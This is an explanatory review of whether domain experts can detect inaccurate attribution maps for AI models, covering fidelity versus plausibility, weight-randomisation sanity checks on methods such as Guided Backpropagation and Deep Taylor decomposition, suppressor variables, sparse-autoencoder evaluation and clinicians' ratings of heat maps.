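# Whether domain experts can tell that an explanation of an AI model is wrong

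## What an attribution claims and how it can be wrong

An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define attribution for a network that turns an input with parts x₁ to xₙ into a score for some class, such as "pneumonia". An attribution method assigns each part a number, its contribution to that score. For an image, software can display these numbers over the picture as a heat map, or saliency map, usually with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it.

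Specialists read attributions because most modern models give an answer without reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, picture a doctor whose model predicts flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. The method describes what the model used, and the doctor judges whether using it made sense. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, name medicine, law and finance as high-stakes fields where such explanations are meant to improve users' trust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, write that radiology heat maps appear beside each prediction on the assumption that the reader will notice when the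 model relies on the wrong part of the picture. That assumption holds only if the heat map is accurate or the reader can tell when it is not.

### Six common methods

The plain gradient is the simplest attribution method. For each pixel, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and plotted the size of that rate. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, also traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way. The pictures are sharper, but its inventors noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

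Deep Taylor decomposition (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*) distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. No share can be negative. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each pattern detector in the last convolutional layer of an image network by its influence on the class score, then keeps the places where the weighted sum is positive. The resulting map is coarser, a blurry patch. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the patch moves from one animal to the other when the class being explained changes, whereas the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

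LIME and SHAP work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random pieces of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs for inputs close to the original. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as the change it makes to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction.

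Attribution methods do not all measure the same thing. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But for someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the predicted capital. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who mistakes a gradient for a contribution will come away with a false belief.

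### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a person expects or knows of the domain, and some researchers, including Han and colleagues, call it alignment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to establish the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complained that researchers often conflated the two. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

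*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that plausibility varies with the reader, so the same heat map can satisfy a student but not a consultant. Fidelity does not depend on the reader, though it does come in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful on every input. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

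### A worked example: the hospital tag

Suppose a model scores pneumonia on a chest X-ray by the rule

score = 0.1 × opacity + 2 × hospital tag

where opacity measures the cloudiness of the lung and the tag is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's marker and 0 if not. A patient has opacity 5 and tag 1. Measured from a baseline of zero for both, the opacity contributes 0.5 and the tag contributes 2.0, for a score of 2.5. Say that the model reports pneumonia above a score of 1, and that this patient does have pneumonia. The prediction is right, and four fifths of the score came from the tag.

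The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a similar real case in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained pneumonia networks on X-rays from different American hospital systems. The reports recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing). A network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from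 those two and 0.815 on images from a third.

A heat map that highlights the cloudy lung would look right to the radiologist but be false. The radiologist would conclude that the model responds to the disease, accept the diagnosis, and perhaps support using the model at another hospital. The same lungs without the tag would score 0.5 there, and the model would miss the pneumonia.

A heat map that highlights the tag looks wrong, but it is accurate because the model does rely on the tag. The radiologist would certainly object, but could conclude either that the model is unsound, which is correct, or that the heat-map software is broken and the model is fine. The heat map alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

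The table adds the two remaining cases, in which a different model really does rely on opacity.

| Map marks | Model mainly uses | Fidelity | Plausibility | Radiologist's likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Opacity | High | High | The model is sound (true) |
| Lung | Tag | Low | High | The model is sound (false) |
| Tag | Tag | High | Low | The model or the map is faulty (it is the model) |
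| Tag | Opacity | Low | Low | The model or the map is faulty (it is the map) |

The two lung rows show the same picture, and so do the two tag rows. A radiologist can use knowledge of pneumonia to judge how plausible a map is, based on whether it highlights the lung or the tag. Telling apart two rows with the same picture requires knowledge of the model.

Real cases are harder than this one for two reasons. The first is that an attribution depends on the baseline, the group of patients used for comparison. For a model that is a weighted sum, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average value in that group. If average opacity is 3 and half of the comparison patients carry the tag, the opacity gets 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 and the tag gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0, so the tag still gets the larger share. But if every comparison patient comes from the tagged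 hospital, the tag gets 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the opacity gets the whole attribution. This is accurate as a comparison among tagged patients but useless to someone deciding whether to use the model at another hospital, and the colours on the map do not show which comparison the software made.

Spurious cues can also appear outside the corners of an image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token helped, but traces of the scanner or the image processing probably ran through the whole image, including the lungs. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, so it could correctly highlight the lung even if the model was recognising the hospital.

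### A wrong prediction, a wrong explanation and a bad rule

People use "the AI got it wrong" to describe at least three different faults, and an expert who spots one may still miss the others.

The model's prediction may be wrong. A patient with clear lungs and a tag scores 2.0 under the rule above, and the model reports pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps reveal such errors, using two networks trained at one American hospital and tested there and at sites in California and Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of its positive findings were false alarms. The team measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure separated true findings from false alarms about as well as chance (0.484 and 0.524 for the two networks, where 0.5 is chance). It did better for one network in Vietnam, at 0.618,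 but the model's own confidence did better still, at 0.685. The team's explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which also lies in the chest. The result suggests that a wrong prediction often comes with a sensible-looking map, although the measure is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment. It checks only whether the map falls on the chest, and no radiologists took part.

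An explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. For example, a patient has pneumonia and the model reports pneumonia, but the map marks the lung when the model relied on the tag. Checking the diagnosis against later tests would not reveal that the explanation is wrong.

A correct explanation can also look wrong because the model relies on a spurious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who kept only the explanations that made sense would have discarded this one and missed the problem with the classifier.

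Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, make similar distinctions and add the reader's own misunderstanding as another source of failure. They want developers to check fidelity first, since that check needs no users. They also count gradient methods as faithful by design because a fixed formula computes what its definition requires. That seems too generous, since a correctly computed result may not show a radiologist what the model used.

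### Knowing that an explanation is wrong without asking people

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring fidelity, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is hard to answer for a reader who has only the prediction and the map, but it has less force for someone who can run the model again. In the worked example, covering the tag lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, while clearing the lung lowers it only to 2.0. A person with no medical knowledge can make this comparison and see that a map highlighting the lung instead of the tag is wrong.

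Nobody can observe a real network's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on differing assumptions. Good formal properties do not guarantee a correct explanation either. Montavon and colleagues required that a heat map's scores add up to the model's output and that none be negative, but noted that a map could meet both requirements by putting the entire score on the first pixel of every image.

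It is easier to establish that an explanation is wrong, and researchers have three main ways to do so. First, they can make a wrong explanation on purpose. Han and colleagues drew their heat maps in Adobe Illustrator and gave each a very low or very high fidelity score, such as 0.05 or 0.95. This gave them complete control over what participants saw, but the models were imaginary and the fidelity scores were assigned rather than measured. Second, researchers can use a model whose true rule they know, as with the pneumonia formula. Third, they can plant a feature in the training data so that they know what a correct attribution should show.

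The remaining way to test an explanation is to alter the model. In a weight-randomisation test, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. If it barely changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network learned. Failing the test counts against the method in general, though a particular map from that method may still highlight the right pixels. Passing the test does not prove much either. The Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed, but LIME agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM on how concentrated the evidence was in the chest for the same network (correlations between LIME and the methods it was compared with ranged from 0.06 to 0.45).

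### Three questions about experts

A specialist who is shown an explanation known to be wrong may or may not notice the error. For the radiologist with the false lung map, noticing would mean suspecting, from what is on the screen, that the model had used something other than what the map shows. Disliking an ugly map does not count as noticing, because the true tag map is ugly too.

If the software prints a low fidelity score beside the lung map, the radiologist no longer has to detect that the explanation is wrong. The remaining question is whether the radiologist will give the map less weight, even though it marks exactly the spot a colleague would have marked.

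A specialist's actions, such as changing a diagnosis, blocking a payment or approving a model for use, do not reliably show whether they doubted the explanation. A radiologist who has read the X-ray independently might distrust an attribution map and keep the diagnosis, while another might never doubt the map and be swayed by it. Better decisions also do not show that anyone recognized a false explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

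## Why an inaccurate attribution can look like a good one

A heat map depends on both the image and the network. If most of the visible pattern comes from the image, the map will show recognisable anatomy whatever the network has learned. Such a map is a confounded attribution, meaning that its appearance depends more on something else than on the model's reasoning. Guided Backpropagation is the best-understood example.

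### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

An image network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. To compute a plain gradient, software starts at the class score and works back towards the pixels, sending a signal down through each unit. The signal at a unit measures how much the score would rise if that unit's output rose, so a negative signal marks a unit whose activity counts against the class. The plain gradient stops the signal only at units that were inactive for this image. Guided Backpropagation has a stricter rule:

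signal passed down = signal received, if the unit was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

A small example shows what the extra condition does. A patch has two pixels, one brighter than average (+1) and one darker (−1), which together make a tiny edge. Three units respond to the patch, with weights (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The score for class A weights their outputs by 2, −1 and −1, and the score for class B weights them by −2, 1 and 1, so whatever raises one score lowers the other.

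The plain gradient is (1, −1) for class A and (−1, 1) for class B, which are opposites, as they should be. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signals, which leaves 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2) for class A and (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1) for class B. After the software scales the two maps for display, they are identical, and both are copies of the patch.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that something similar happens in a three-layer network with random weights and many filters (a filter is a set of weights that the network applies to every small patch of the image). A random filter is active on a patch only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. The active filters differ in every other respect, so on average they point along the patch itself. If the weights are independent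 Gaussian numbers with standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter to the map at patch y is

c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

which is the patch, rescaled. Guided Backpropagation adds these contributions with positive weights only, and doing so for every patch reassembles the picture. The plain gradient adds them with positive and negative weights that cancel out, and the result is noise.

The copying works well because the filters are small. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When they connected every unit to the whole image instead, even 70,000 units produced a worse copy than 64 small filters.

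After training, the map copies only part of the image. The first filters of a trained network mostly detect edges, so smooth patches no longer activate them and drop out of the map. Later layers remove more, leaving mostly outlines on a clean background.

This filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, but the change made VGG-16, a standard image network, label it a busby (a fur hat). The plain gradient's map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also compared maps for randomly chosen pairs of classes on 10,000 images, and again the plain gradient's maps differed far more than Guided Backpropagation's.

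### Edges that look like medical findings

Doctors often look for outlines. An irregular border, for example, is a standard sign of melanoma, and it was one of three criteria that two dermatologists used to compare heat maps with skin lesions in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023). The study did not include Guided Backpropagation, but that technique's map would trace the border of a lesion because the border has strong contrast. A dermatologist could reasonably conclude that the network had used the border's irregularity, when it might have relied on the colour. The map's blank background would add to this impression by making it look as if the network did not use the surrounding skin.

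Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heat maps from a trained network with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data. The two looked strikingly similar, most of all for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector also marked features that seemed relevant to the network's answer, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that a person looking at such a picture risks confirmation bias.

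"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains that an inaccurate attribution can look good partly because of how convolutional networks work. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

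Some methods use the image more directly in producing the map. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank baseline to the picture, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Both methods give a black pixel, whose value is zero, an attribution of zero whatever the network does, provided integrated gradients uses a black baseline. A white handwritten digit on black will therefore be visible in the map even if the gradients are random numbers. The black areas around the body in a chest X-ray would stay blank for the same reason, so the map would seem to pick out the patient.

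### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues designed the weight-randomisation test to distinguish such pictures from explanations. Starting with the layer nearest the output, they randomised one layer after another, recomputing the heat map each time, until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others intact. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. They compared the maps by correlating pixel rankings and measuring visual similarity.

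Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later ran the test on more methods. The table combines the main results.

| Method | What happens to the map when the later layers become random | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | It changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | It changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The object stays visible, but positive and negative scores are scrambled | Adebayo and colleagues |
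| Guided Backpropagation | It hardly changes | Both |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Guided Backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM) | It hardly changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | It hardly changes, though its sign sometimes flips | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT (compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input) | It changes | Sixt and colleagues |

The result for integrated gradients shows that visual inspection is unreliable here. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the map after they had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the correlation between the old and new signed scores had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

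"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" originally reported that the Guided Backpropagation map did not change however much of the network was randomised. Sixt and colleagues found that a programming error had kept the maps fixed when the early layers changed. The map does respond to changes in the early layers, but not to changes in the last ones. This agrees with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the early layers determine which patches of the image remain in the map.

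Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. If developers trained a network on X-rays with shuffled diagnoses, its attribution map might outline the lungs as well as if the diagnoses were correct.

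### Why Deep Taylor decomposition ignores the last layers

Deep Taylor decomposition fails the test because the shares of the score it passes down are never negative. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its share to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. The explanation of "cat" starts with the whole score at the first unit, and the explanation of "dog" starts with it at the second.

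One layer down, the split is 70/30 for "cat" and 40/60 for "dog". Two layers down, the splits are 61/39 and 52/48. Five layers down, they are 57.2/42.8 and 57.0/43.0, so the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this follows from how the methods calculate the shares. Each layer multiplies the shares by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. Multiplying C by any vector v gives (γᵀv)c, which is the same pattern c at a different strength. The last layer can then change only the strength of the map, and scaling the map for display removes that difference. Convolutional layers slow this convergence because their units pass shares only to nearby positions. Negative values can prevent it. DeepLIFT, which mixes positive and negative contributions, was the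 only one of the eight modified methods to avoid it in the experiments.

The proof does not cover all the other methods. Guided Backpropagation fails instead because it blocks negative signals, and the evidence that some methods fail is experimental. That evidence is fairly convincing. On VGG-16, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses the same rule as Deep Taylor produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a picture containing both animals.

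The last layers matter because they combine the evidence. In the pneumonia rule, the weights of 0.1 for opacity and 2 for the hospital tag would be in the last layer. Swapping them would turn a model that relies on the tag into one that relies on the opacity. A heat map that ignores the last layer would be the same for both models.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers took so long to notice the fault. Nobody has a correct map for comparison, so it is easy to blame the network when an explanation looks unreasonable. The usual test images contain one kind of object, and a map that ignores the class will still highlight it. For some uses, the fault may do little harm. For example, Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain, so simple local features can predict it, and the later layers have no conflicting evidence to resolve.

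### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the results of Adebayo and colleagues. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a good map will mark it, but a map from an untrained network may mark it too. In that case, the method can't be judged by how similar the two maps are.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a network had to ignore something conspicuous. In one, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In a second task, they combined two photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso counted towards the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object, and the maps it produced for the trained network clearly differed from those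 for an untrained one. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. They do accept that a method is useless for explaining a model if it does not depend on the model.

Their results are compatible with the earlier ones. They compared networks trained on different tasks, and training can change the early layers, which do affect Guided Backpropagation's maps. They did not compare one network's maps for two different classes, the case in which Nie and colleagues found that the map barely changed.

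In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. The usual measure gives higher scores to methods whose maps differ more before and after the network is randomised. Two pictures of random noise look very different, so a method that ignored both the image and the network and returned noise would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which may have helped the plain gradient method pass.

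The second part of their objection is that a faithful map should not change completely, because the network does not. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, the network cannot respond to it either, so a good map will leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the less active group will have more influence under random weights no more than about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have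 stayed similar too.

They then compared the methods by occlusion, blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell, on average, over 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. One possible reason is that image networks depend heavily on the high-contrast patches it marks. But the result depends on how the regions are removed. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network on what was left. In that test, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, and worse than a random choice of pixels.

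*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomisation also matters, although every saliency method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

Binder and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that the test reliably shows whether randomizing the model's weights affects the explanation at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

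A narrower criticism of Guided Backpropagation still holds, which is that its map depends on only part of the model and hardly at all on the class. A radiologist who asked for one map explaining "pneumonia" and another explaining "no pneumonia" would probably get two similar pictures of the chest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods from July 2026, still uses Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

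*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such failures to people using a method to answer a question it was not built for.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that these maps represent the input information the network used and do not score the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped uncover spurious correlations. On this view, a Guided Backpropagation map is false only if someone reads it as an attribution, but a doctor who sees it next to a diagnosis has good reason to read it that way.

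### Suppressor variables

An accurate attribution can also mislead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes suppressor variables, which influence a model's predictions even though they are statistically unrelated to the outcome.

For example, let s be the severity of a disease and n a patient's dehydration, and suppose that the two are unrelated. A blood marker rises with both, so x₁ = s + n. A second test measures only dehydration, so x₂ = n. The best model for severity subtracts one from the other:

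x₁ − x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

A patient with s = 2 and n = 3 has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. Relative to a baseline of zero, the marker contributes +5 and dehydration contributes −3, which add up to the correct prediction of 2. This attribution describes the model accurately, since setting x₂ to zero raises the prediction from 2 to 5.

A doctor might well read the −3 as a fact about the disease, such as that dehydration protects against it or makes it less likely. This is false because x₂ on its own carries no information about s. The size of the weight doesn't show how important dehydration is either. If the second test reported half the value, so that x₂ = n/2, the model would become x₁ − 2x₂, and dehydration would seem twice as important as the marker. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns of this misconception in a similar two-variable problem.

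A suppressor is nearly the opposite of a spurious cue such as the hospital tag. Dehydration does not predict the label, but it belongs in the model because it corrects the marker. If s and n have equal variance, the marker's correlation with severity is about 0.71, and correcting for dehydration raises it to 1. A specialist who called dehydration irrelevant and persuaded the developers to remove it would make the model worse.

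Common attribution methods give importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced artificial data for testing this, with 64 features and a linear rule. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods* reduced the problem to two features and derived formulas for the scores popular methods would give. Several of these methods could not give the suppressor a score of zero when the features were correlated. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the tests to images and non-linear problems, using Tetris-like shapes whose positions fix the correct answer in advance.

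These papers count any importance given to a suppressor as an error, and they question whether fidelity should be the standard for a correct explanation. The disagreement is partly about what "correct" means. The value −3 is right if an explanation is supposed to report what the model used, but wrong if it is supposed to identify signs of the disease. Clinicians usually want to know both, and a single number cannot show both.

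Gjølbye and colleagues developed a method called PatternLocal to address the second question. It starts with a simple local approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and converts the weights into a description of how the features vary with the signal. For a linear model, this amounts to replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, this is the variance of s for the marker and zero for dehydration. PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. However, if the dehydration test broke down, the predictions would go wrong, and an explanation that gave x₂ no importance would not help find out why.

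### Readable features from random language models

In language models, the structure of the text can make an inaccurate explanation look good, as edges can in images. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. They rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something the model computes, such as whether a passage contains legal terms.

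People judge features much as they judge attributions, by looking at the text that activates a feature and asking whether the feature makes sense. Because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have another language model do this work by writing a description of each feature. They then score the description by how well a model can use it to pick out the text that activates the feature.

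Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the equivalent of the weight-randomisation test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model random numbers in place of words, with new numbers each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore required a consistent input for each word, but not a model that had learned anything.

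Heap and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but they suggest that language already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics appear rarely, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure. Features in random models tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of words in the later layers. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe correctly, so it earns a high score without reflecting anything the model learned.

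The finding holds less well for the small models, where the gap between trained and random versions was wider. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

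Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In their most successful variant, each dictionary item had to stay close to its random starting direction. This variant scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). But each item could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning. When they gave the weights that determine which text activates each feature fixed random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

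Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to count how many a sparse autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered between 7% and 9% of the features. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features. The researchers present this as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not as a verdict on the technique.

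*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests a better check, which is to repeat the training from different random starting points. The paper also reports high scores for features from a random network, in this case an untrained GPT-2, but those features did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. Repeating the training tests the procedure, which a reader can't do by studying one feature's description, however carefully.

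## Specialists' ratings of methods that fail fidelity tests

Deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backpropagation produce maps that hardly change when the last layers of a network are randomized. When a panel of eye clinicians rated 13 attribution methods, these two came first and second.

### Fourteen clinicians and thirteen methods

In *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues (2021) trained the image network Inception v3 on 84,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The network classified each scan as normal or as showing one of three diseases: new blood vessels under the retina, swelling caused by diabetes, or drusen, small deposits that make one layer bumpy. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test scans correctly.

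Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists, with a median of five years' experience in retinal diagnosis, rated heat maps of 60 scans, 20 for each disease, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant). The scale measures clinical relevance, so a clinician can answer by comparing the map with the scan, without thinking about the network.

The researchers subtracted each clinician's mean score and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5, so a median of 3.85 is high within the clinicians' own ranges but is not a raw score of nearly four out of five. The ratings in the table come from the study's preprint, *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020). The weight-randomisation results beside them come from tests that Adebayo, Sixt and their colleagues ran on other networks.

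| Method | Median rating | Middle half of ratings | Map when later layers become random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 | 3.23–4.07 | Hardly changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.29 | 3.09–3.97 | Hardly changes |
| SHAP (better of two versions) | 3.26 | 2.53–3.96 | No result |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | 2.32–2.95 | Object stays visible, signs scrambled |
| DeepLIFT | 2.47 | 2.06–2.82 | Changes |
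| Plain gradient | 2.44 | 1.96–2.72 | Changes |
| Occlusion | 1.71 | 1.52–1.96 | No result |

The plain gradient and DeepLIFT, whose maps do respond to the last layers, were rated much lower. Occlusion was rated lowest. It covers the scan with a 64-pixel square, one position at a time, and records how the network's output changes, so it measures the network's behaviour more directly than any other method in the list. But a 64-pixel square is too coarse to trace the edge of a small pocket of fluid.

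The clinicians said they preferred Deep Taylor because it covered more of the diseased area. They also noticed that every method except SHAP mostly marked boundaries, which is the main symptom of a map that copies edges. SHAP also marked the inside of swollen regions, but only parts of them, and this lowered its score. Nothing in the ratings suggests that the focus on boundaries made the clinicians doubt the maps, and they had little reason to, since the boundary of a swelling is a sign of disease in an OCT scan.

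Some clinicians found the blue specks that mark negative evidence distracting. Deep Taylor's maps have no blue specks because the method doesn't allow negative shares, which also makes it ignore the last layers. The clinicians may therefore have liked its maps partly because of this flaw. That can't be the whole reason, though, because another method that shows only positive evidence, which the study calls Saliency, scored only 2.61.

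The clinicians on the panel agreed moderately with each other, and most pairs' ratings correlated at about 0.5. The highest correlation was 0.76, while the ratings of one optometrist with less OCT experience correlated slightly negatively with those of two of the ophthalmologists. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said they would like an explainable system to assist them in practice.

Singh and colleagues warn in their discussion that Guided Backpropagation acts as an edge detector and does not reveal how the model decides. They give no such warning about Deep Taylor, which they present as the best of the 13 methods.

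### Heat maps against ophthalmologists' outlines

In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) used two measurements instead of ratings. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and active macular degeneration in OCT scans. In active macular degeneration, fluid collects in or under the retina. They then compared 14 attribution methods, averaging the maps from five networks for each method.

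The first measurement compares a heat map with lesions that experts had outlined pixel by pixel:

D = 1 − 2 Σ RᵢSᵢ / (Σ Rᵢ² + Σ Sᵢ²)

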